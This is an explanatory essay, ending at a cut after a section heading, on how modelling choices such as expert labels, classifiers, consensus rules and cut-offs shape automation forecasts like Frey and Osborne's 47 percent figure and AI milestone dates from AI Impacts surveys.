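# How modelling choices change expert forecasts of automation and AI timelines

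## Two kinds of forecast built from expert judgement

Forecasts of automation estimate how much human work machines could take over, or when they will be able to. There is little historical data on new technology, so many forecasters start from the opinions of people who know the technology and use statistics to turn those opinions into one figure. The figure is usually either the percentage of jobs that machines could do or the year by which AI will probably have reached some milestone, such as doing every task better and more cheaply than a person.

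The best-known percentage comes from Frey and Osborne (2013), who estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, meaning automation with computer-controlled equipment. In an OECD working paper, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) put the US figure at 9 percent. They used the same probabilities, which Frey and Osborne had derived from expert opinion, but handled them differently.

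Dates vary just as widely. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of a 50 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts, a research group, has since put similar questions to much larger samples of AI researchers. For its 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. They defined HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, and for that the 50 percent year was 2116. They call the gap surprising, since machines that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation.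 In the next round, from December 2024, the dates moved earlier, to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site.

The percentage and the year can both be read from one graph, with time along the bottom and the share of work that machines could fully take over up the side. Frey and Osborne tried to estimate the share at a loosely specified time, "perhaps a decade or two" ahead. For FAOL, the surveyors set the share at 100 percent and look for the year.

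### Occupations, jobs and tasks

An occupation is a category of work, such as baker. A job is the work of one person at one workplace, such as what a particular baker does at a particular bakery. A task is a piece of that work, such as checking whether the ingredients have gone off. People use "occupation" and "job" interchangeably in everyday speech, which can cause confusion here because a forecaster can rate or predict at any of these levels. The level is called the unit of analysis, and the result can depend heavily on it.

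Many forecasts of the percentage kind draw on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, count 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in it. Each occupation has written descriptions of its tasks (such as "Examine trays to ensure that they contain required items") and numerical scores for the abilities, skills and knowledge it requires. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low score and open-heart surgery of a high one. Labour market analysts supplied the original data, and surveys of workers and occupational experts keep them up to date.

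Frey and Osborne concede that O\*NET was not designed to measure automation, and using its scores for another purpose can mislead. They cite a warning from the economist Alan Blinder, who studied which jobs firms could move abroad. Earlier researchers had used O\*NET data to rank jobs by how easily they could be moved, and their rankings placed lawyers and judges among the easiest and rated data entry keyers and telephone operators as nearly impossible to move.

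To get from occupations to a share of workers, a forecaster also needs the number of people in each occupation. US agencies publish employment and wages under the codes of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). O\*NET's categories are a little finer (accountants and auditors are separate, for instance) but correspond closely to SOC. International data often follow another scheme, the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). Applying a US result to another country therefore requires a crosswalk, a table that matches SOC codes to ISCO codes, though the match is often not one to one.

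PIAAC, the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, is a survey of individual adults in many countries that covers what they do at work, their skills, their education and their pay. Two bakers with different duties have separate records in PIAAC but share one row in O\*NET. However, the PIAAC data that Arntz and colleagues used had only two-digit ISCO codes, which were too coarse to show which of several US occupations a given worker belonged to.

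### From question to headline

Both kinds of forecast follow the same sequence of steps. The examples here are Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate and the 2047 date from Grace and colleagues.

| Step | Share of jobs | Date of a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Pose a question | Could current equipment do all the tasks of this occupation? | When could unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? |
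| Choose experts | Machine-learning researchers, after a workshop in Oxford | Researchers with recent papers at six AI venues |
| Record answers | A judgement on each of 70 occupations | Three pairs of a year and a probability from each person |
| Code the answers | 1 for automatable, 0 for not | A smooth curve through each person's three points |
| Extend or combine | A classifier gives a probability for all 702 occupations | The average of everybody's curves |
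| Apply a cut-off or read off a median | Count the workers in occupations above 0.7 | Find the year at which the average curve reaches 50 percent |
| Publish a headline | 47 percent of US employment | 2047 |

A classifier is a statistical program that learns from labelled examples. Here the examples are 70 occupations, each labelled 1 or 0 by experts and described by nine O\*NET scores. The program learns how the scores relate to the labels, and can then estimate the probability that an unlabelled occupation would be labelled 1. Its estimates therefore reflect the experts' judgements, whether or not those judgements were right.

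Frey and Osborne argue that this process can correct the odd mistaken label, because a stray 1 among many similar 0s has little effect. That seems fair for scattered mistakes, but the process does not correct mistakes that consistently lean in one direction. For example, Lippolis (2019) argues in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries* that if the experts tended to regard the jobs they knew at first hand as safe, the classifier would learn that tendency and apply it to every occupation in the data.

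For dates, the corresponding tool is the cumulative probability curve, which gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year and so never falls. Suppose a researcher sees a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. A curve through those points fills in the years between them, and its median is 2045, the year in which it crosses 50 percent. The researcher thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by then, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2045. The spread around the median can be very wide. For example, the respondents whose collective median for HLMI was 2047 also gave it a collective 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027.

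"Median" causes some confusion because it can refer to people or to curves. Müller and Bostrom reported the median respondent's answer, which is the middle one when all the answers are ranked. Grace and colleagues average the individual probability curves into a pooled curve and take the year at which it reaches 50%. The two methods can give different years from the same answers.

Each step discards information. A label of 0 or 1 cannot show that most of the work could be automated but a difficult part could not. An average curve hides how much respondents disagreed, and AI Impacts notes that individuals disagreed a lot in its 2023 survey. Readers cannot tell from the final number which step affected it most.

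### Feasibility, cost, adoption and job loss

A headline about automation can mean that a machine could do a task, that using the machine would be profitable, that someone has handed the task over to a machine, or that a worker has lost a job. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the others.

Both kinds of forecast ask experts about technical feasibility, and for AI and written work there is now some direct evidence. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded about 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent of the time by the third quarter of 2025. These figures do not apply to whole occupations, because the study covered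 only tasks that a language model can at least attempt. They also do not show whether any employer would want to use the results.

Much automation that is technically feasible would cost more than it saves. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, imagine a small bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. A camera and a trained vision system could check the ingredients for spoilage. But checking food quality makes up only about 6 percent of a baker's duties, so the bakery would save around $14,000 a year at most, far less than the system would cost to develop and maintain. Across US businesses, they found that tasks worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for tasks open to computer vision. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* compares that 23 percent with the 80 percent of vision tasks that are technically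 feasible to automate.

Economists often use "exposure" to mean the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks of a job. The bakers are exposed to computer vision in this sense, but we can't infer from this whether they will keep their jobs.

The cost-effective share also depends on modelling choices. Li and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Svanberg's, also studied 420 vision tasks but assumed firms could automate part of a task, not just all or none of it. They estimate the cost-effective share for individual firms at about 11 percent of the pay attached to those tasks, with most of the saving coming from partial automation. The share rises sharply if one supplier can spread the development cost over the whole economy. They expect the same economics to hold for language models, though they measured only vision tasks.

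A machine may go unused even if it works and is profitable. Frey and Osborne recall William Lee, who invented a stocking-knitting frame in 1589 and sought a patent from Elizabeth I. She refused out of concern for the hand-knitters, and the guilds' hostility eventually drove him out of the country. Among modern obstacles, Arntz and colleagues list legal liability, a shortage of staff who can run the new systems, and customers who prefer a human for services such as nursing. They also cite a 2015 survey in which just 4 percent of German firms had started, or were about to start, projects under "Industrie 4.0", the government's scheme for digitally connected industry.

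Adoption also does not determine what happens to the worker. People can move to tasks the machine does not do, and cheaper production can raise demand enough to create new jobs. Arntz and colleagues cite one estimate that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. This is a single estimate from an earlier wave of technology, and many people can lose their jobs despite a net gain, but it shows that adoption can occur without reducing the total number of jobs.

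Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." Headline writers have been less careful with similar figures. The OECD described 14 percent of jobs as "highly automatable", but Robotics and Automation News ran the headline *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018). The article's opening sentence uses "affect" instead of "end", which is a different claim, and the OECD's own words appear only later.

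Specialists also confuse the claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may still have forecast adoption, and Grace and colleagues mention this misreading as one possible reason for the late FAOL date.

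### What sensitivity means

A forecast's sensitivity to a choice is how much its headline result changes when one defensible choice replaces another and all else stays fixed. The change is in percentage points for a share of jobs and in years for a date. The choices must be defensible because a blunder would change any forecast, and the interesting cases are those where two competent researchers could reasonably have chosen differently.

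The hardest part of the definition to meet is "all else stays fixed". The fall from 47 to 9 percent does not meet it, because Arntz and colleagues changed the unit of analysis, the source of task data and the statistical model at the same time. The gap between HLMI and FAOL does not meet it either. Respondents considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before answering the FAOL question, and only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Both gaps are large and worth explaining, but neither can be attributed to a single choice without further work.

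The 2023 survey provides a much cleaner case because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of each timing question. One group received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For HLMI, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. The form of the question is the natural explanation for this roughly 17-year difference. By contrast, small code changes and better data cleaning moved the HLMI date in the 2022 results by one year, from 2059 to 2060.

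A forecast's high sensitivity to a modelling choice does not show which option is correct. Grace and colleagues do not know whether either version of the question is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. A forecast that barely changes may also be wrong, since every version may inherit the same mistake from the same experts. The size of the effect also depends on the other modelling choices. Lowering a risk cut-off from 0.7 to 0.6 changes nothing if no occupation has a probability between those values, but it would add millions of workers to the high-risk group if retail sales jobs did.

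## From 70 rated occupations to 47 percent of US jobs

Frey and Osborne lacked past data on machine learning in the workplace, and they also thought that economists' usual approach was out of date. That approach assumed that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules. An influential 2003 paper had given driving through city traffic as an example of a non-routine task, but by 2010 Google had announced self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne instead started from the problems that engineers had yet to solve. In 2017 they published a peer-reviewed journal version, with the same 702 occupations and the same kind of classifier.

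### The workshop and the labels

The labels come from a workshop at Oxford University's Engineering Sciences Department. For each occupation, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET tasks and job description. They asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought equipment could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. They tried to allow for task simplification, where engineers change the work so that a machine can do it. Amazon's warehouse robots, for instance, navigate by reading bar codes on the floor, which is much easier than recognising their surroundings.

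Frey and Osborne labelled 70 of the 702 occupations, 37 as automatable (1) and 33 as not (0). They gave cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and fast-food cooks a 1, and surgeons, clergy, plumbers and waiters a 0. They chose the occupations whose labels they were most confident about, rather than a random sample, and argue that this reduces the risk of subjective bias.

The raters could have given a 1 to any occupation where machines could do most of the tasks, which would have produced more 1s. They could also have considered the equipment they expected to exist by a specific year. Frey and Osborne could have drawn the 70 occupations at random, or kept the raters' disagreements by recording the yes-share, the fraction of experts who answered yes. They do not report how any of these choices would have affected the 47 percent estimate.

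It isn't clear whose judgements the labels are. In 2013 Frey and Osborne wrote that they had labelled the occupations themselves, together with the researchers. In *Automation and the future of work*, a later article defending the estimate, Osborne and Frey (2018) attribute the labels to the experts, who they say judged each task, not the job as a whole. Coelli and Borland (2019), two economists at the University of Melbourne, point out in *Behind the headline number* that Frey and Osborne do not say how they combined several people's opinions into one label.

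According to some later papers, 70 experts attended the workshop and an occupation needed 75 percent agreement to receive a label. Neither detail is in the 2013 paper or the 2018 article, and Coelli and Borland, who worked from the journal version, found no agreement rule there. In the 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne thank 15 people by name for suggestions, including economists such as Claudia Goldin, but do not say which of them rated anything. They mention no vote or threshold of agreement, only their own confidence in the labels. Perhaps a later author heard about the 75 percent directly from Frey or Osborne. The figure of 70 experts looks like a mix-up with the 70 occupations.

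Coelli and Borland mainly object to the labels. Accountants and auditors got a 1, which should mean that machines could do all of their tasks. That is hard to reconcile with O\*NET's task list for them, which includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials about financial and regulatory matters, and recommending changes to a firm's operations. The classifier did not correct the label and gave accountants a probability of 0.94.

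They also object to the condition about big data. Raters who assume the data already exist ignore the work of collecting them, which can be a large part of a job. Thirteen of the occupations labelled 1, such as loan officers and market research analysts, are what economists call non-routine cognitive work, and 12 of these have average or above-average O\*NET scores for getting information. The condition serves to direct attention to what algorithms can do with data once someone has collected them, but it pushes the labels towards 1.

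Coelli and Borland also suspect that technologists overrate technology, as surgeons have overrated their own treatments. They may be right about this workshop, but they are guessing, because their evidence comes from other fields.

### Three bottlenecks and nine scores

A classifier also needs a numerical description of each occupation, and Frey and Osborne based theirs on a theory of what makes work hard to automate. They argue that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that avoids three bottlenecks. The first is perception and manipulation. Robots at the time could not reliably recognise objects in a cluttered room, handle irregular ones, or recover after dropping something. The second is creative intelligence. A program can easily produce something new, but its programmers would have to specify what makes a new idea valuable. The third is social intelligence,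 which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. Software was poor at recognising emotion in real time, and chat programs still failed to pass as human in an annual competition.

Nine O\*NET scores represent the bottlenecks. The table gives Frey and Osborne's average for each score, on a scale from 0 to 100, across the occupations they gave a low (under 0.3), medium or high (over 0.7) probability of automation.

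| Bottleneck | O\*NET score | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
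| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

Coelli and Borland count 246 job characteristics in O\*NET and find no detailed argument for choosing these nine. Writing, design, visualisation or complex problem-solving could equally have represented creative intelligence. O\*NET has two ratings for most characteristics, one for importance to the job and one for the level the job demands. Frey and Osborne explain that they used the level ratings because the scale comes with concrete examples of what a machine would have to do. They report no headline figure for any other set of scores.

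In the table, the high-risk occupations average 36 for manual dexterity and the low-risk ones only 22, the opposite of what we would expect if dexterity were a bottleneck to automation. Coelli and Borland found that the three perception and manipulation scores had no clear relation to the labels of the 70 occupations. Across the full list, however, all three scores rise with the predicted probability of automation. Watch repairers, for example, have a predicted probability of 0.99.

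This may partly be because manual jobs tend to need less originality and persuasion, so they can look automatable on average even if dexterity makes a job harder to automate when all else is equal. A simpler model that Coelli and Borland fitted to the labels gives some support for this. With the other eight scores held fixed, jobs that need more manual dexterity or involve more cramped work are less likely to be labelled automatable. Jobs that need more finger dexterity or, strangely, more negotiation are more likely to be. Coelli and Borland warn that the scores are correlated, so it is risky to read much into any single effect. They also note that a true bottleneck should be enough to prevent automation by itself, however easy the rest of the job is to automate, and they are unsure whether Frey and Osborne's model can represent this.

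A weaker version of the odd pattern remained when they made predictions with simpler models, so they attributed it to the hand-labelling rather than the classifier. The choice of occupations supports this explanation. None of the 70 is in the installation, maintenance and repair group, and only two are construction trades (plumbers, labelled 0, and sheet metal workers, labelled 1). A classifier therefore had very few labels from which to learn about skilled manual work.

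### How the classifier works

An occupation's nine scores act as coordinates, so occupations with similar scores lie close together. The classifier estimates the probability of a 1 for each unlabelled occupation.

All the models that Frey and Osborne tried give each occupation a hidden score, f, which can be any number. The higher it is, the more automatable the occupation. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns it into a probability:

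P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 2 gives about 0.88, and an f of −2 gives about 0.12. An occupation reaches the risk cut-off of 0.7 at an f of about 0.85.

The models differ in how f depends on the nine scores. In logistic regression (also called a logit model), f is a weighted sum of the scores, so ten extra points of originality change f by the same amount whatever the other eight scores are. A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over many possible functions, in which occupations with similar scores probably have similar values of f. The 70 labels then make some of these functions much more probable than others, and the prediction for a new occupation is an average over all the functions, weighted by their probabilities. Because these functions don't have to be weighted sums, the model allows for interactions between scores. For instance,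 dexterity might matter only in jobs that need little originality.

A formula called the kernel, or covariance function, sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. In the exponentiated quadratic kernel, the similarity between two occupations a distance d apart is proportional to e^(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is an adjustable length. The similarity is 61 percent of its maximum at a distance of ℓ and about 1 percent at 3ℓ. The rational quadratic kernel combines many values of ℓ, so the similarity can fade more slowly. Frey and Osborne tried both, along with a linear kernel that is equivalent to logistic regression.

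They also set the starting average of f to zero, so an occupation very unlike any of the 70 gets a probability near 0.5. This is a sensible way to express ignorance, but 0.5 is below the cut-off, so workers in that occupation don't count as being at high risk.

Some of the final probabilities contradict the labels, as Frey and Osborne intended. Six of the 70 occupations ended up on the opposite side of 0.5 from their label. Waiters, hunters and trappers, maids, and transport and storage managers were labelled 0 but received probabilities above 0.5, while surveyors and judicial law clerks were labelled 1 but received probabilities below 0.5.

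Osborne and Frey present the algorithm's 0.94 for waiters as a success, and mention that Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One chain is weak evidence about such a large occupation. Alternatively, the raters may have noticed something about waiting tables that none of the nine scores measures.

### What the accuracy score measures

To compare the models, Frey and Osborne randomly split the 70 occupations into two halves, fitted each model to one half, and checked its predictions for the other. They did this 100 times and averaged the results. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 than to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

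The exponentiated quadratic kernel had an AUC of 0.894, the rational quadratic 0.893 and the linear model 0.827. Their order was the same on log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes. Frey and Osborne therefore used the exponentiated quadratic kernel for their estimates. They do not report whether the 47 percent figure would have been different with the other two models.

Coelli and Borland's results suggest that simpler models would have produced a higher headline figure. In their employment data, which exclude the self-employed, Frey and Osborne's probabilities put 48 percent of workers above the 0.7 cut-off. A logit model fitted to the same 70 labels puts 54 percent above it, and adding squared terms and interactions raises the share to 55 percent.

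An AUC of 0.894 is high, but it measures performance only on the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne were most confident about. The other 632 include all the ones they found harder to judge. Similarly, testing an essay-marking program only on essays that every teacher considers either excellent or terrible would give little evidence of how well it marks the harder ones in between. The random splits don't solve this problem because both halves come from the same 70 occupations.

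The AUC also measures only agreement with the labels, so a model that reproduced a consistent mistake by the raters would still score well. Frey and Osborne are careful about this at one point, concluding only that their judgements were "systematically and consistently related" to the O\*NET scores.

Frey and Osborne are less careful when they write that their findings were "robust to the choice of the 70 occupations", a claim they also make in a set of slides. Their test shows that a model trained on half of the labelled occupations can predict the labels of the other half. It doesn't show what would have happened with a different 70, or how stable the 47 percent figure is within the existing 70. The second would have been easy to check. They had 100 models, each trained on a different half, and could have used each one to predict all 702 occupations and calculate a high-risk share, meaning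 the percentage of workers in occupations above the cut-off, but they report only the average accuracy.

Another important problem for the 47 percent is that two models with the same AUC can produce different high-risk shares. The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks occupations, while the high-risk share depends on the probabilities themselves. If f were halved for every occupation, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every probability would move towards 0.5. Only occupations that started above about 0.845 would still be above the 0.7 cut-off. Based on Coelli and Borland's figures, the high-risk share would fall from 48 percent to about 39 percent.

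### From probabilities to a headline

For the final predictions, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on all 70 labels. The resulting probabilities range from 0.0028 for recreational therapists to 0.99 for telemarketers, and most are close to 0 or 1. Frey and Osborne suggest reading them as a rough timeline, in which a first wave of automation takes the jobs with probabilities near 1, progress then slows while engineers work on the bottlenecks, and a second wave follows.

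Coelli and Borland think the bunching is much more likely to be an artefact of combining this type of model with labels that split almost evenly between 1 and 0. Osborne and Frey had already argued in 2018 that the scores are extreme because most occupations are clear cases for the model, and that its success in predicting held-out labels justifies this confidence. They cite the AUC, but it can't show whether the confidence is justified because, as the halving example shows, it is the same for moderate and extreme probabilities. The log-likelihood is better evidence because it is lower when a model is confident and wrong. But it too comes from the 70 occupations with the clearest labels, and a model that is rightly confident about those may be overconfident about the rest.

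The probabilities also don't show when occupations will be automated, because the raters answered a question about state-of-the-art equipment that mentioned no dates. An occupation at 0.9 resembles the occupations rated 1 more than an occupation at 0.6 does, but machines won't necessarily take it over sooner.

In the last step, Frey and Osborne divided occupations into three risk groups, with cut-offs at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and added up 2010 US employment in each. This put 47 percent of workers at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. They give no reason for choosing 0.7 and no total for any other cut-off, though their graph of employment by probability allows a rough estimate. Coelli and Borland calculated that the high-risk share is 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9. Lowering the cut-off only to 0.6 adds more than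 11 percentage points, because it brings in occupations such as maids (0.69), janitors (0.66) and stock clerks (0.64).

A cut-off also treats all occupations on the same side of it alike. Every roofer (0.90) counts as a full worker at high risk and every janitor counts as zero. Frey and Osborne could have added up the probabilities instead, counting a roofer as 0.90 of a worker and a janitor as 0.66, but they do not report that total.

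"The Future of Employment" leaves out about 4.6 million jobs, 3 percent of the total, most of them in catch-all categories for which O\*NET had no data. This has little effect on the 47 percent estimate, which would be about 45 percent if none of those jobs were at high risk and about 49 percent if all of them were.

### What Frey and Osborne say they claimed

Osborne and Frey wrote in 2018 that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They describe it as an estimate of how exposed existing jobs were to recent technology, and say it did not address the pace of automation. They argue that 47 percent is not outlandish because agriculture's share of the workforce fell from over 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now. Their word "exposed" is a little misleading, since a label of 1 required machines to be able to do all of a job's tasks.

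The 2013 paper contains the disclaimers that they quote, but Frey and Osborne also made stronger statements in it. They wrote that they expected the jobs at risk could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and that computers were likely to replace most workers in transport and logistics. When defending the work against a lower OECD estimate, Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". These statements gave readers some reason to take the 47 percent as a forecast. Coelli and Borland accept that Frey and Osborne meant only potential job loss, and they judge the method on those terms before testing it against later employment.

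A decade later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do. Of their three bottlenecks, social intelligence had changed the most. In 2013 they had considered it safe from automation partly because chat programs were poor at conversation, but language models had since become good at it. They now expect remote work to be easier to automate, and think that long-standing relationships which depend on meeting in person will stay with humans. On creativity, they argue that AI recombines existing work well, but that nobody knows what to optimise for when the goal is something entirely new. They still think manual work in unstructured settings is hard to automate. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Frey works, summarises their view as that generative AI has widened the scope of automation but will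 also make many jobs easier for people with lower skills.

In the same article they criticise economists who judge whether a job is automatable from the fraction of its tasks that machines can do. One of their examples is the lamplighter, a job that disappeared although nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. A list of its tasks would have made the job look safe. This is a good objection, but it also applies to their own 2013 labels, which were based on lists of tasks too. A lamplighter would have got a 0 unless somebody at the workshop had thought of the electric street light.

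Frey and Osborne's reappraisal of social intelligence also affects how to read their 2013 probabilities. The 2013 model gives writers and authors a 0.038 chance of being automatable, and applications software developers 0.042. People can do both jobs remotely and largely in text. If high scores for originality and persuasion protect such work less than they assumed, these probabilities are too low. Changing the kernel or cut-off would not correct them, because the assumption is already in the labels.

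## Choosing the statistical model and the cut-offs

Frey and Osborne's labels don't show whether the raters disagreed, but a later survey in Austria shows how much such disagreement can affect the estimates. In *The future of employment revisited*, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) asked 35 experts about roughly 100 occupations, published the share who answered yes for each, and fitted several models to the answers. Their estimates of the high-risk share range from 12 to 57 percent, depending on the model and on how much agreement they required before labelling an occupation.

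### The Austrian survey

Lorenz and colleagues ran the survey online from 7 December 2017 to 7 January 2018. They presented it to Vienna meetup groups for data science and deep learning, let people pass it on to their peers, and approached leading Austrian companies directly. The 35 respondents included 21 machine-learning and AI experts and 14 company representatives.

The respondents went through a list of the most common occupations in Austria and answered yes or no for each, or skipped it. The question was whether algorithms or mobile robots would take over the occupation's typical tasks "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". This is easier to say yes to than Frey and Osborne's question, which covered all of an occupation's tasks and had no time limit.

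The published list contains 99 occupations, with yes-shares from 0.033 for childcare workers to 0.933 for accounting and bookkeeping clerks. The experts often disagreed about the occupations in between. They split evenly on pharmacists (0.500) and leaned slightly towards yes on secretaries (0.607) and accountants (0.633).

A binary model needs a label of 0 or 1 for each occupation it learns from. Lorenz and colleagues gave an occupation a label only if at least 75 percent of the answers agreed. This consensus rule gave 29 occupations a 0 and 16 a 1. For general office clerks, exactly 75 percent of the answers were "yes", so one more "no" would have left them without a label. The remaining 54 occupations got no label, so the binary model could not learn from them. The fractional model could learn from all 99 because Lorenz and colleagues trained it on the share of "yes" answers for each occupation.

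Lorenz and colleagues took their data on workers from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. Only the German records had four-digit ISCO codes, which are detailed enough to match workers to the rated occupations, so the researchers fitted their models to German workers and applied them to 2,051 Austrians. The models use each worker's age, education, test scores and employer, and how often the worker does each of 40 tasks, such as selling or writing reports. A daily task counts as 1, a task done more than once a week as 1/2, and one done less than once a month as 1/30. Applying the models to Austrians assumes that tasks are related to the ratings in the same way in both countries. This seems reasonable, because Lorenz and colleagues found that German and Austrian workers had very similar tasks and skills.

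### One curve, two kinds of training data

Their binary model is a logit:

P(y = 1 | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β′X))

Here β′X, a weighted sum of the worker's characteristics X, takes the place of the hidden score f in Frey and Osborne's models. The fractional model is:

E(y | X) = e^(β′X) / (1 + e^(β′X))

Both models use the logistic curve, since multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula's right-hand side by e^(−β′X) gives the right-hand side of the first. They differ in y, which is a label in the logit and a yes-share in the fractional model. The logit predicts the probability that the label is 1, while the fractional model predicts the average yes-share for workers with characteristics X.

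The standard way of fitting the two models is the same too. If p is the model's prediction for a worker, the best weights are those that maximise the sum over all workers of

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is y/p − (1 − y)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = y. A fractional model trained only on workers with identical characteristics and the same y will therefore predict exactly the yes-share. If y is instead a label of 1, the expression keeps rising as p approaches 1, so the prediction gets as close to 1 as the fitting procedure allows.

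Suppose there are 1,000 such workers and 60 percent of the experts said yes about their jobs. The fractional model gives each worker 0.6, which is below the cut-off of 0.7, so the high-risk share is zero. Now suppose the researchers keep the same experts, answers, curve and cut-off, but first convert the yes-share into a majority label. Since 60 percent is a majority, every worker gets a 1, the model predicts almost 1 for all of them, and the high-risk share is 100 percent.

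Under a 75 percent consensus rule, these jobs would have no label. The model would still give the workers a probability, but that probability would depend entirely on which labelled occupations their jobs resembled.

The extreme predictions arise because condensing the experts' answers into a single label per occupation loses information, not because the data are yes/no. A researcher could instead train a logit on each expert's separate answer. With 100 experts, each worker would then contribute 60 ones and 40 zeros, for a log-likelihood of 100 × [0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)]. This is also greatest at p = 0.6, so the binary model would give the same result as the fractional one.

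### How far each choice moves the result

The table gives the percentage of Austrian workers with a predicted value above 0.7 in each version that Lorenz and colleagues ran.

| Model | Unit of analysis | 50 percent rule | 75 percent rule | 90 percent rule | Yes-shares, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Individual jobs | 24 | 45 | 57 | |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Individual jobs | 25 | 48 | 54 | |
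| Fractional | Individual jobs | | | | 12 |
| Fractional | Occupations | | | | 20 |

Linear discriminant analysis, another way to predict a label, estimates the typical characteristics of workers labelled 1 and workers labelled 0, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each label is for a given worker. Under the same consensus rule, its high-risk share is always within three points of the logit's. This is a weak test of whether the choice of model matters, because in its standard form the method also calculates probability as a logistic function of a weighted sum of the worker's characteristics. However, Coelli and Borland compared a logit with Frey and Osborne's more flexible Gaussian process and found a gap of only about six points.

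The consensus rule matters far more. Raising it from 50 to 75 percent adds 21 percentage points to the logit model's high-risk share, and raising it to 90 percent adds another 12.

The proportion of yes labels falls slightly as the rule gets stricter. Under the 50 percent rule, 37 of the 99 labelled occupations get a yes (37 percent), compared with 16 of 45 (36 percent) under the 75 percent rule and 4 of 12 (33 percent) under the 90 percent rule. These are counts of occupations rather than workers, but they suggest that the high-risk share rises for some reason other than a larger proportion of yes labels.

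Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty in the labels. If the training data include occupations that the experts disagreed about, similar workers often have different labels, so the model gives them middling probabilities. A strict rule removes these occupations. The remaining labels are easier to tell apart, so the model makes more confident predictions, including for workers in occupations outside the training data.

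Overfitting may also contribute under the 90 percent rule. The logit has about 70 weights to estimate, but only 12 occupations are left, including hairdressers and childcare workers in one group and transport clerks in the other. With so many weights, the model could probably separate the workers in the two groups almost perfectly, which would push most of its predictions close to 0 or 1. Lorenz and colleagues do not report how many workers this version used.

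The usual comparison is between the logit, with a high-risk share of 45 percent, and the fractional model, with 12 percent. These versions differ both in how they code the answers and in which occupations they are trained on. The table also includes a logit with the 50 percent rule, which gives every occupation a label, so this version was presumably trained on the same 99 occupations as the fractional model. Its high-risk share is 24 percent. By this reckoning, leaving out the contested occupations accounts for 21 of the 33 points, and replacing yes-shares with labels accounts for the other 12. We can't check whether the split would be the same if the two changes were made in the other order, because Lorenz and colleagues do not report a fractional model for the 45 consensus occupations alone.

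Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they were most confident about, which resembles using a strict consensus rule. The Austrian results suggest that this choice raised their 47 percent estimate, but don't show by how much.

### What a prediction of 0.7 means

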